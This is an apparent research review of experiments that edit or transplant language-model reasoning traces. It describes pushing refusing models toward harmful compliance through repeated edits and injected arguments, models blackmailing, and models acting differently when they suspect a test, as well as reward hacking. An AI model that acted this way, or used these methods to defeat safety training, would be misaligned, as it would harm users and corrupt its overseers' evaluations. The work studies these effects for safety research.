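The researchers tested these methods in five settings across three models. In two settings, they tried to make DeepSeek R1 comply, once with ordinary harmful requests and once after telling it that its developer would retrain it if it refused. The other aims were to stop DeepSeek R1 from blackmailing, to change how a model behaves when it suspects a test, and to influence reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of its task. In each setting, success meant that the model showed the behavior the researchers were steering toward.

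Random insertion worked best in most settings. Targeted substitution did best only on reward hacking, perhaps because the phrases it targeted there better predicted the behavior. Rejection sampling did no better than leaving the reasoning alone, however many interventions the researchers allowed. It usually removed the phrase, mostly within one or two attempts, but this did not change the outcome.

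None of the three methods raised compliance with harmful requests much above 0%. This is weaker evidence for disposition than it appears, because the researchers report that the model refused almost immediately and left little reasoning to edit. Random insertion shows the problem most clearly. With a 0.0067 chance of insertion at each word, a refusing trace of 60 words (an invented length) has a (1 − 0.0067)⁶⁰, or about 67%, chance of receiving no insertion. Many traces may therefore never have been edited, so the near-zero rate is little evidence of how the model responds to an edited trace.

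The researchers then added text to the user's message that encouraged the behavior they wanted. They had tuned this text for each setting by trying variants on about five runs each and building on the best. With the added text, the model reasoned for longer about harmful requests, and editing the trace had a measurable effect. This result is weaker than it would be with the original prompt, because the added text had already moved the model toward complying.

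In one example, a request about insurance fraud, the unedited model noted that the request was fraudulent and refused. When one edit replaced its statement of refusal with a statement of willingness, it reconsidered, noted the fraud again and still refused. After two edits, it stopped objecting and complied. The model did not simply follow its trace, since it still refused after the first edit, but the prompt did not fix its answer either. The example suggests that the model tends to return to refusal and that repeated edits can overcome this tendency. However, it is a single request, which the researchers probably chose for illustration.

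They also examined 30 cases in which targeted substitution had failed to produce compliance, using a language model to judge the trace and the answer separately. In 25 cases (83%), the model had reasoned toward refusal in words that the program didn't detect, and then refused. In the other 5 (17%), the model had reasoned toward compliance but refused in its answer. In several of these, it had written out the harmful content in its reasoning and then declined to provide it.

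The researchers read this as mainly a detection problem, since the model rarely ignored a trace that had been fully redirected. The first group also supports another reading, because in each of those 25 traces the model returned to refusal, or stayed there, in words the experimenters had not listed. As in the fraud example, the model's disposition affected what it chose to write, and a longer list of phrases might only push it toward other wording. The 17% is also a share of the failures, not the share of all redirected traces that the model overrode, and with 30 cases the true figure could lie anywhere between about 7% and 34%.

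### Edits to passages about being tested

The setting on test awareness matters because evaluations are unreliable if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being evaluated. The researchers used a version of Nemotron, an open-weight model, that had learned in training to write code with type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) when it noticed signs of a test and to leave them out otherwise. Type hints are harmless, so they are a convenient marker of whether the model thinks it is being tested.

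In the researchers' example, the prompt contained a sign that the model was being tested. The model noticed it, said so in its trace, and wrote code with type hints. When the researchers replaced the start of that remark with a claim that the model was in real use, the model accepted the claim and left out the type hints, even though the prompt still contained the sign.

So a written conclusion about being tested can control the behavior even when the evidence in the prompt contradicts it. But training had deliberately tied this behavior, a code-formatting habit, to test cues, and such a habit is probably easier to change than a refusal. An experimenter could check whether a model refuses partly because it suspects a test by making the same edit to traces that end in refusal and counting how many still end that way.

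### Why the two studies disagree

Macar and colleagues found that on-policy edits had strong effects and off-policy edits had weak ones. The steering comparison found nearly the reverse, although both studies tested blackmail scenarios and a version of DeepSeek R1. The results probably differ because the studies used "on-policy" for two different operations. Macar and colleagues selected sentences that expressed a wanted meaning, such as doubt. The steering comparison used rejection sampling, which only discards sentences that contain unwanted words, so the model can still express the same idea in other words.

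An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at some point in a trace the model's next sentence falls into one of three groups:

| Next sentence | Probability | Chance of blackmail afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The threat, in words on the list | 30% | 90% |
| The threat, in other words | 60% | 90% |
| A doubt about the threat | 10% | 10% |

Without edits, the model blackmails 82% of the time. Rejecting sentences with the listed words leaves the other two groups in a six-to-one ratio, and the rate falls only to 79%. Selecting a sentence that expresses doubt lowers it to 10%. Both edits use only sentences the model would write itself. The resilience experiment supports this explanation. It also rejects sentences, but by meaning and throughout the trace, and removing the planning sentences this way clearly affected the outcome.

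The off-policy results need a different explanation, and one possibility is repetition. If each prewritten insertion independently had a 10% chance of permanently changing the model's course, a single insertion would usually fail, but at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time. Random insertion added text at intervals of about a tenth of a typical trace, so it had many chances to work, including some late ones after the model had already returned to its original plan.

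The prewritten text in the steering comparison may also have been stronger. Its printed examples state the desired conclusion outright, whereas Macar and colleagues inserted mild remarks, such as a general expression of uncertainty. A model can agree that it isn't sure and still carry on with its plan, but it has to contradict a stated conclusion to carry on.

The studies also measured different things. Macar and colleagues started from traces that ended in blackmail and measured how much an edit at a chosen position changed the blackmail rate. The other researchers counted successes over whole runs, including runs that would have gone the desired way without an edit. Their zero-edit figures give that baseline but not the effect of a single edit at a particular point.

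An experiment to decide between these explanations would use one model, one set of blackmail traces and one judge. It would compare four edits at the same positions: selecting a resampled sentence with the wanted meaning, rejecting resampled sentences that contain listed words, rejecting those with the unwanted meaning, and inserting a blunt prewritten statement. It would make each edit once in some runs and repeatedly in others. If the type of on-policy edit explains the disagreement, selecting by meaning and rejecting by meaning should both have larger effects than rejecting by wording, even with a single edit. If repetition explains it, the prewritten statement should have little effect the first time and steadily more with each insertion. If bluntness matters, one blunt statement should have a larger effect than one mild remark from the same source.

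To study refusal, the experiment would have to include harmful requests. It would also need a model that reasons at some length before refusing, because otherwise the results would hit the same floor near 0%.

### Safety text at the start of the trace

Both studies examined what it takes to change the direction of a model's reasoning once it is underway. Editing the very beginning of the trace avoids most of the difficulty of doing this. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method for inserting text into a trace whenever a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be the marker that opens the trace, a word such as "wait" in the middle, or the marker that closes it. The researchers tested all three and found that inserting text at the beginning worked best, so most of their results use that position.

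To make models safer, they inserted a brief sentence in which the model describes itself as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. The sentence comes almost word for word from the opening of a well-known safety prompt for Llama 2, an older open-weight model, with "you" changed to "I". It does not mention harm or refusal.

The main test was XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words (for example, asking how to kill a Python process). A language model sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusals counted as errors on both kinds of request, so a model could not score well by hedging.

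Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, refused fewer than 20% of the 200 harmful requests on their own and answered nearly all of the 250 harmless ones. Inserting the sentence raised refusals of harmful requests by roughly 40 percentage points. It reduced answers to harmless requests by less than 2 points in the two larger models, but by more in the smallest model and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers suggest that small models are worse at telling a tricky harmless request from a harmful one.

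On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of 450 harmful requests, the insertion raised the refusal rate by up to 26.9 points. With both the full Llama 2 safety prompt and the inserted sentence, the 32-billion-parameter model refused about 87% of these requests, nearly 20 points more than with the safety prompt alone. The inserted sentence repeats the opening of that prompt, so most of the gain must come from where the words appeared and whose voice they were in. In the researchers' attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, later reasoning drew more on text inside the trace than on text in the prompt. That fits the result, although attention alone doesn't establish what causes an answer.

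The sentence's content had a large effect, even though it gives no reason to refuse anything. Perhaps the model associates the phrase with refusals, since it is common in safety prompts and may often have appeared near refusals in the models' training data. The sentence could also lead the model to consider what a responsible assistant would do. A longer, more explicit version, which told the model not to produce harmful content and to check whether the request was dangerous, raised refusals on XSTest by about another 10 points. It also cut answers to harmless requests by more than 10 points.

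The same sentence had less effect when it was inserted later. With a safety reminder already in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model refused about 70% of harmful requests when the sentence was inserted at the start and about 50% when it was inserted later. The share of harmless requests it answered rose slightly, from about 96% to 98%, as expected if the later sentence simply had a weaker effect. On SORRY-Bench, moving the insertion to the middle or the end lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of the same DeepSeek family, where most of the variation in outcomes had disappeared within the first few sentences.

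A prewritten self-description is off-policy by Macar and colleagues' definition, yet it changed the outcome for about 80 requests. Its position may also explain why, since at the start of a trace there is no earlier reasoning for it to contradict and no plan for the model to return to. The models also matter, because these distilled models had little tendency to refuse that could counteract the sentence in either direction, whereas the blackmail traces came from models that had already settled on a plan.

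Refusal rates on both benchmarks stayed about the same when the researchers rewrote the inserted sentence in the second person, addressing the model as "you", which a model would seldom do in its own reasoning. In the example they print, the model continues in the second person for one sentence, declines, and then uses "I" for the rest of the trace. Matching the model's usual style seems to matter little at this point in a trace, which is one more reason to think the foreign sentences in the blackmail experiment failed because they weren't connected to the reasoning around them.

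*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also tests STAR1-32B, the same 32-billion-parameter model after further training on about 1,000 examples that reason from safety guidelines. The inserted sentence raised its refusal rate by only 3 to 5 points on XSTest and by 0.2 to 1.8 points on SORRY-Bench, where 0.2 points is a single answer out of 450. The sentence and the requests were the same for both models, so the difference comes from the training, but STAR1-32B already refused most of the harmful requests and had little room to refuse more. Inserting a sentence that leans toward compliance would avoid this limit. If STAR1-32B's refusal rate then changed as much as the original model's, the training would only have changed the starting rate, whereas a very small change would mean that the training had made the model less responsive to its reasoning trace.

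## Moving the start of a trace from one model to another

When researchers insert a safety sentence at the start of a trace, they use the same one for every request. The start of another model's trace is more specific, because that model wrote it about the request being tested. Giving the same opening to several models measures both the effect of its content and how the models' dispositions differ.

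### One sentence in two related models

The smallest transplant of this kind moves one sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written and drew 15 continuations of each from both that model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different base model but the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. For the request about identity theft, the mean compliance scores were:

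| What the opening sentence does | Llama-8B (source) | Qwen-7B (receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the crime as a topic the writer is trying to understand | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Does the same in slightly different words | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Sets out to work out how to teach the crime | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Mentions a worrying question that someone is asking | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Notes that someone is asking the writer about the crime | 0.00 | 0.13 |

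The openings at the two extremes had nearly the same effect in both models. The opening about teaching the crime transferred poorly, scoring 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model. Scores for that opening varied a lot from run to run, so the difference of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.16 and, on its own, could be due to chance.

The appendix repeats the test on five more requests, which brings the total to 28 openings, and the same pattern appears. Twelve openings scored 0.11 or less in the Llama model, and 11 of them scored 0.15 or less in the Qwen model. Ten scored at least 0.77 in the Llama model, and all ten scored at least 0.88 in the Qwen model. The other six scored between 0.18 and 0.60 in the Llama model, and all six scored higher in the Qwen model, by 0.28 on average.

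One simple explanation is that both models respond to the openings in the same way, but the Qwen model leans further toward complying. If its odds of complying were three times as high, scores of 0.39 and 0.32 would become 0.66 and 0.59, while 0.98 would only become 0.99. The observed scores were 0.64 for the opening that scored 0.39, and 0.51 and 0.60 for the two that scored 0.32. So the receiver may still have a disposition of its own despite the agreement at the extremes, because a decisive opening leaves little room for that disposition to change the score.

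Nine of the 28 openings say that a user or another person is asking for the material, and all nine scored 0.07 or less in the Llama model and 0.15 or less in the Qwen model. Fourteen take up the task as the writer's own, and these averaged 0.75 in the Llama model, with a range of 0.18 to 0.99. Perhaps mentioning a requester leads the model to consider who wants the material and why, while an opening without one resembles the start of a solution to a maths problem, but six requests are too few to establish this.

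Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the link between openings and outcomes from their shared teacher, but they did not test this. A test would need a receiver with a different teacher, since any reasoning model might react to these sentences in the same way. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) gives indirect support for their suggestion from mathematics. Some teacher models recover badly when unrelated reasoning interrupts their trace, and students distilled from them did too, even when trained only on the teacher's correct traces. Distillation can therefore pass on how a model reacts to a given text, even when the training examples never show that reaction.

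The transfer test also ran in only one direction, from the Llama model to the Qwen model, and did not include the teacher. It used requests on which the Llama model's outcome depended on the trace it happened to write, so the results provide little evidence about requests that the Llama model always refuses. The comparison omits the Qwen model's own openings, so it is unclear how far the transplanted sentences moved that model from its usual behavior on these requests.

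### Whether a longer trace can change the outcome

On requests like these, the Llama model's outcome usually settles within a few sentences, while GPT-OSS-20B's settles more gradually. This affects how much further reasoning can change the outcome.

Let qₖ be the probability that the model ends up complying, given the prompt and the first k sentences of its trace. This equals the average of qₖ₊₁ over all the sentences the model might write next, weighted by how likely each one is. A new sentence can raise or lower the probability, but the average change is zero. Doob's inequality therefore limits how often a nearly settled outcome can become uncertain again. If the probability of complying is c, the chance that the model's own writing ever raises it to a level a is at most c/a, however long the trace runs.

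With the nine openings that mention someone asking, the Llama model complied in one of 135 runs, a compliance probability of about 1%. The chance that this probability later reaches 50% as the model reasons is therefore at most about 2%. Later sentences mostly elaborate an outcome that the first has already settled. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probability stays away from 0 and 1 for longer, so later parts of the trace can still decide the result.

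The limit applies only to text that the model writes in its usual way. Blocking the end marker to force a longer trace, or repeatedly inserting text, changes how the sentences are produced. In the insurance fraud example, DeepSeek R1 went back to refusing after one edit but complied after two.

The contrast between the two models is less certain than it looks. Yamaguchi and colleagues plotted the variation against relative position in the trace, so if GPT-OSS-20B writes shorter traces, a "gradual" decline may cover only a few sentences. An average over 32 prompts can also look gradual when each prompt settles abruptly at a different point. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the researchers' plots of individual traces, for three prompts per model, also show gradual changes for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers chose the prompts separately for each model, and GPT-OSS-20B's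 were milder. On most of the full prompt set, GPT-OSS-20B reached the same outcome in every trace, so there was little variation for later sentences to reduce.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation explains the difference. A student trained to imitate finished traces may learn to write what looks like deliberation without learning to use it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for reasoning that leads to good outcomes. They also note that GPT-OSS-20B has 20 billion parameters and the Llama model has 8 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training method from that of size. If their explanation is right, findings from small distilled models may overstate how much the first sentence matters in models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

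### Two hundred words from a safer or less safe model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, moved longer openings between more models. They gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to six open-weight reasoning models. Five were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, comes from another family with different training data and methods. The safety score is the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe, so a higher score means safer answers, whereas a higher score from the StrongREJECT grader means more harmful ones.

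The researchers then took the first 200 words of the traces written by the least safe of the five related models (1.5 billion parameters) and by the safest (32 billion). Every model continued from each set of openings and wrote its own answer:

| Receiver | No transplant | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
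| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Two cells are self-transplants, in which a model continues from its own openings. The 1.5B model's score went from 14.01 to 13.31, and the 32B model's went from 72.20 to 74.44. With 313 requests, a score near 72 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so both changes are within sampling noise. Cutting a trace after 200 words and restarting it therefore has little effect by itself. Text from another model might still disrupt the receiver, but disruption alone would not explain why the 7B and 8B models became less safe with one donor's openings and safer with the other's.

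The six receivers still differed widely when they continued from the same unsafe openings, with scores from 13 to 77. The 1.5B model gave unsafe answers to about 271 of the 313 requests, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking to only 73. On at least 198 requests, then, the 1.5B model answered unsafely and Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered safely after the same opening. Because the openings were identical, the difference comes from how each receiver continued the trace and how it answered.

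A model's usual safety score did not predict how well it resisted a bad start from another model. The 32B model lost 37 points, the most of any receiver, and ended below the 8B and 14B models, which had originally been less safe. Much of its safety seems to depend on how it begins a trace, and it recovered poorly from a bad start.

Even when the 32B model itself continued from the "safe" openings, about a quarter of its answers were unsafe, so some of the openings probably leaned toward helping with the harmful request. This may be why the safety score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the safest receiver, fell from 95.21 to 84.35 (34 more unsafe answers), even though the openings came from the safest of the other models. The safety test has no self-transplant for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but on harmless requests its own openings changed its score by less than a point, which suggests that transplanting itself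 did not cause the drop.

Peng and colleagues report that openings from the 32B model raised the safety scores of the four smaller related models by 91.7% on average, and that openings from the 1.5B model lowered the scores of the four larger ones by 36.4%. These are averages of relative changes, so models with low starting scores count for more. The 1.5B model's score rose from 14 to 51, a gain of 265%, while the 7B model gained 77%, the 8B model 23% and the 14B model 2%. Without the 1.5B model, the average gain would be 34%. In percentage points, the two effects are about the same size, with an average gain of 20 and an average loss of 21.

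The 14B model's gain of 1.58 points is five requests out of 313. Elsewhere, the paper reports three-run averages for this model of 68.69 without a transplant and 49.20 with the unsafe openings, rather than 67.75 and 47.59. Those differences are about as large as the gain, so the safer openings may have had no effect on this model. It already scored within five points of the donor, so it had little to gain.

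### Dividing the gap between opening and receiver

For some pairs of models, Peng and colleagues tested both openings in both receivers, including the self-transplants. This allows the split between content and disposition that a one-way swap can't provide. Besides the safety test, the appendix has such data for harmless requests from XSTest, where the score measures helpfulness, and for 500 mathematics problems. The table below works out the split in percentage points, with each effect calculated in both orders:

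| Test | Models compared | Gap with their own openings | Effect of changing the opening | Effect of changing the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 1.5B and 32B | 61.1 | 37.8 or 39.3 | 21.8 or 23.3 |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests | Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 32B | 12.4 | 8.4 or 9.2 | 3.2 or 4.0 |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 1.5B and 32B | 13.6 | 9.6 or 12.4 | 1.2 or 4.0 |

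The opening accounts for 62% to 64% of the gap on harmful requests, 68% to 74% on harmless ones and 71% to 91% in mathematics. The order of the swaps hardly matters for harmful requests, since the two values nearly agree. The result is close to the 51% to 59% that came from content in Yang and colleagues' steering experiment, although that experiment replaced whole traces within one model.

A good opening seems to help a weak model more in mathematics, where the task has a right answer, than on harmful requests. With openings from the 32B model, all five related models scored between 91.2% and 92.4% in mathematics. The 1.5B model scored 91.2%, higher than the 89.8% the 32B model had scored on its own. On harmful requests, the same five models scored between 51 and 74 with openings from the same donor. A weak model can apparently finish a good solution more reliably than a permissive model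 can finish a cautious line of reasoning.

Each receiver wrote everything after the first 200 words, so the receiver's share does not measure disposition in the narrow sense of how a model reads a finished trace. The opening's share may also include more than the effect of an opening, because a refusing trace can be shorter than 200 words. In that case the transplant contains the whole trace, including any plan to decline.

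Peng and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow the stance of injected reasoning without reassessing it, and they then train models to override it. Their data support this conclusion much better for the distilled models than for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which gave safe answers to more than three-quarters of the requests after the unsafe openings. All six receivers date from 2025, and none of the studies discussed here moves safety reasoning into a model released in 2026. Newer models may behave more like Qwen3-4B-Thinking than like the distilled models, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

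### What a donor's trace carries in ordinary tasks

A transplant can help a receiver by guiding its reasoning or by giving it the answer. Safety experiments seldom separate the two, but *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so for ordinary problems. Four weaker models received traces written by three stronger ones on competition mathematics (AIME), multiple-choice questions that need specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The researchers divided each trace into ten parts and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. At each step they either forced an answer or let the receiver continue reasoning.

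Receivers given a donor's complete trace performed almost as well as the donor. On AIME, the receivers solved between 16% and 46% of the problems on their own, while the donors solved between 70% and 84%. With a complete trace, the average gap between receiver and donor shrank to 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic.

The same partial trace can supply only an answer in one setup and useful reasoning in another. When the receivers had to answer AIME problems without reasoning further, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the correct number appeared in the donor's trace, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88.11% of their first correct answers came before that point.

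Both percentages are approximate. The researchers searched the trace for the correct number, so an intermediate result that happens to equal the final answer can make the answer seem to appear too early. The 88.11% may also include problems that a receiver could have solved without help. A further analysis avoids this by using only problems the receiver had failed alone and text that did not yet contain the answer. The receiver then succeeded in 494 such cases. A language model judged that 235 of these partial traces offered a general approach, 234 offered concrete intermediate results, and 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

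On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the receivers already differed before they saw any of the donor's reasoning, and stayed in roughly the same order through much of the trace. Under forced answering, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the donor stated the answer, probably because receivers often knew or guessed it themselves. Refusal seems closer to MMLU-Pro than to competition mathematics, since every receiver has some tendency to refuse before it reads any of the donor's trace. Peng and colleagues' six models ranged from 14 to 95 without a transplant.

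The same method would work for refusal. An experimenter could find the first sentence in which a donor's trace states a decision to decline, then transplant the trace up to that sentence, both with and without it. If receivers refused more only when the sentence was included, the effect would come mostly from the stated decision. If they also refused more without it, the earlier reasoning would matter too. The openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues moved suggest that the earlier reasoning does matter, because they state no decision and many still settled the outcome in both models.

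Some studies find that donated reasoning helps much less. Li and Goyal gave ten models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace on mathematics problems that the receiver had solved at most once in eight attempts. Each receiver then solved about 20% to 35% of its own hard problems, but none solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were too hard for all ten. Rates were higher on coding problems, up to 47.3% on the shared set, but most of the donated text there already contained the answer. Cheng and colleagues used every problem, including many within the receiver's reach, which probably explains much of the difference. A partial trace helps most when the receiver can do the remaining steps. Receivers also gained no more from their own teacher's traces than from those of other strong models.

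Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, gave the same traces to seven receivers with 2 to 70 billion parameters. How much a correct trace helped depended mostly on the receiver. On grade-school arithmetic problems, it repaired 49% to 99% of a receiver's own errors, while the averages for each donor ranged only from 67% to 73%. They then asked each donor to rewrite its trace with a hidden mistake. How often these traces turned a correct answer into a wrong one depended more on the donor (averages from 15% to 77%) than on the receiver (27% to 63%). Larger receivers were not always harder to mislead, since the 70B model was misled more easily than a 14B one on all four benchmarks.

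The range across donors is wide partly because the donor with the lowest figure, a DeepSeek-R1 model, often refused to corrupt its trace and returned a correct one instead. Without it, the range would run from 32% to 77%, still somewhat wider than the range across receivers. The receivers had little reason to question the text, because Aggarwal and colleagues put it in the prompt and told them to answer using the logic provided. None of the receivers was a reasoning model, so this experiment can't show whether a model that reasons before answering would have caught the mistakes.

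## Inserted errors and whether models notice them

Several experiments test whether a model notices a mistake in its own reasoning trace. They use ordinary questions, where a wrong step is easy to define. A refusing model is in a similar position when a complying sentence is inserted into its trace, since it can follow, correct or ignore the sentence.

### The adding-mistakes test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predates today's reasoning models. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing an explanation of about four sentences before each answer. A second model then rewrote one sentence of the explanation so that it contained a mistake. The researchers kept the explanation up to and including the mistake, then had the first model write the rest and choose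 an answer.

In the printed example, the correct calculation is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%, but the mistaken sentence changes 24% to 20%. The model used the wrong figure and got 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

The researchers plotted the share of unchanged answers against the position of the mistake and summarized each task by the area over that curve. An area of 0 means that mistakes never changed the answer, and an area of 1 means that they always did. The area was 0.52 for algebra problems, 0.31 for logic questions, between 0.15 and 0.23 for the next four tasks, and 0.11 and 0.07 for two sets of grade-school science questions. The trace mattered most on tasks where the model did poorly without one. Without any reasoning, the model got only 28% of the algebra problems right, compared with 96% of the easiest science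 questions.

Consistent with this, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues found this with a simpler test that compares answers with and without a reasoning trace. They did not repeat the mistakes test at every model size.

The researchers compared the new answer with the original one, not with the answer from a fresh continuation from the same point without a mistake. On algebra the model was right only 43% of the time even with reasoning, so its answers probably varied between continuations anyway, and some of the 0.52 may come from this variation.

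The other weakness, which matters more for later models, is that an unchanged answer can mean either that the model ignored the trace or that it corrected the mistake while writing the rest. Lanham and colleagues treated unchanged answers as a sign that the model had reached its conclusion before reasoning. This was reasonable for four-sentence explanations from a model that seldom backtracked. Reasoning models backtrack often, so an unchanged answer from them doesn't show that they ignored the trace.

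Researchers still use the test to measure whether a trace is faithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses it as one of four such measures, with corrupted traces written by a 7-billion-parameter model. A steady refusal rate could come from either cause, so researchers who apply the test to refusal need to read what the model wrote after the edit.

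### Recovery in reasoning models

Models that weren't trained to reason can also correct errors planted in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of this on models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. All of them corrected some errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. On a mathematics benchmark, two ordinary chat models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model.

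Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, separated noticing a problem from recovering from it. They tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and coding. They used four kinds of unhelpful text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
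- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that ended in a wrong answer

The researchers first showed a model the question and the text and asked it to judge the text, for example whether it addressed the right question. Most models judged the first three kinds well and the fourth badly. The researchers then put the same text into the model's trace and let the model continue. Accuracy fell for all four kinds. Unrelated reasoning caused one of the steepest drops, even though the same models had easily identified it as unrelated.

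A model can pass a detection test and still follow the text it would have flagged. Given only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and often worse, in three model families. Adding a remark that prompted the model to think again helped a lot after wrong attempts, but accuracy stayed well below what the models reached when they started from scratch.

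*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gives a different explanation for four ordinary chat models. It attributes their failure to correct themselves mainly to not noticing errors as they write, since inserted expressions of uncertainty did steer them away from wrong paths. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the error's location, so failing to notice errors can't be the whole problem for these models either.

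### Errors that stay in the trace but not in the answer

A reasoning model can also give the right answer after its reasoning trace reaches a wrong one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into traces on two sets of mathematics problems and let the model continue reasoning. They scored the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

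Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the inserted error within the trace on fewer than 6% of the grade-school problems. On 55% to 78% of the grade-school problems, they left the error uncorrected but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, reached the right conclusion within the trace on 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of a harder set. It got another 20.1% and 10.8% right, respectively, without a correction in the trace.

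Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorized the answers or were solving the problem again after the trace. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, and also when they hid the question so that the model had only the corrupted trace. They also found that the models' activations during the answer differed between runs with and without an inserted error, even when both answers were right. Adding this difference to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. An error can therefore affect a model's processing even when the model doesn't mention it.

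Without an inserted error, this silent recovery almost disappeared, with at most 1.9% of problems having a wrong trace and a right answer. Phan and colleagues infer that models don't use this ability on their own mistakes. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap. A model's own traces mostly go wrong on problems it can't solve, whereas the inserted errors also affected problems it would otherwise have solved, where it had a right answer to recover.

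These results complicate any experiment that treats the last words of a trace as the model's decision. DeepSeek R1 did something similar with harmful requests in the phrase-substitution experiment, where it occasionally reasoned toward compliance and then refused. It is unknown whether the same mechanism is responsible, since these refusals could come from safety training that acts only on the final answer.

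### A planted answer, and an attempt to extend the test to refusal

*[Postmortem] CoT Edit Resistance Experiments* (2026), a researcher's personal account from May 2026, describes planting a blunter error, a false final answer, in the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 196 mathematics problems. In 98% of runs, the model then wrote backtracking words such as "wait" or "actually". It corrected the answer in 31% of runs when the false answer came 10% of the way through the trace, and in 51% when it came 70% of the way through. In the other runs, it alternated between the right answer and the planted one until it ran out of tokens, without ever settling on the planted one.

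The 98% probably overstates how often the model reacted to the planted text. Models in this family often write "wait" in ordinary traces, and the account gives no rate for unedited ones. The rise in corrections when the text is inserted later in the trace is more informative. A model that has already worked out most of a solution has more of its own text to compare with the false answer.

The researcher then tried to apply the method to safety. They chose Qwen3-8B and 24 harmful requests on which it reasoned at some length before refusing. They cut each refusing trace at 40% of its length, added an argument for complying in versions of about 50, 250 and 550 tokens, and let the model continue. None of the 72 runs ended in compliance, so the experiment could not show which traces, depths or arguments made a refusal more fragile.

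The researcher attributes the failure partly to using requests that Qwen3-8B refused too firmly, without first checking whether any edit could change its answer. They also think that using an explicit argument led the model to rebut it. The longest version produced a clean refusal every time, while the 250-token version produced three runs that looped and one borderline answer.

That contrast is weak evidence, because four unusual runs out of 24 against none out of 24 could easily arise by chance. Zero compliance in 24 runs at one length is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. Still, the result fits the insurance fraud example, in which DeepSeek R1 returned to refusing after a single edit. The experiment might have worked with different requests. Qwen3-8B's compliance score averaged about one half on the broader prompts of Yamaguchi and colleagues, so many of those requests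 are probably close enough to the boundary between refusal and compliance for an edit to change the outcome.

In a related test that did produce harmful answers, Yang, Lee and colleagues had models solve a harmless problem and inserted a harmful question into the trace, along with text designed to defeat safety training. In each of three model families, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers. This may be because small models are less likely to take up the inserted question, rather than because they are safer. The larger models were also more easily drawn off course by short unrelated passages in mathematics. When the researchers put the attack in the user's message instead, the trend with size reversed for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

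### How often models detect an edit

Recovery tests measure whether a model reaches the right outcome. Napa and colleagues instead tested whether models can report that someone has changed their trace. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model questions from graduate-level science, competition mathematics and a mixed exam that also covers social science and the humanities. None of the questions concerned safety.

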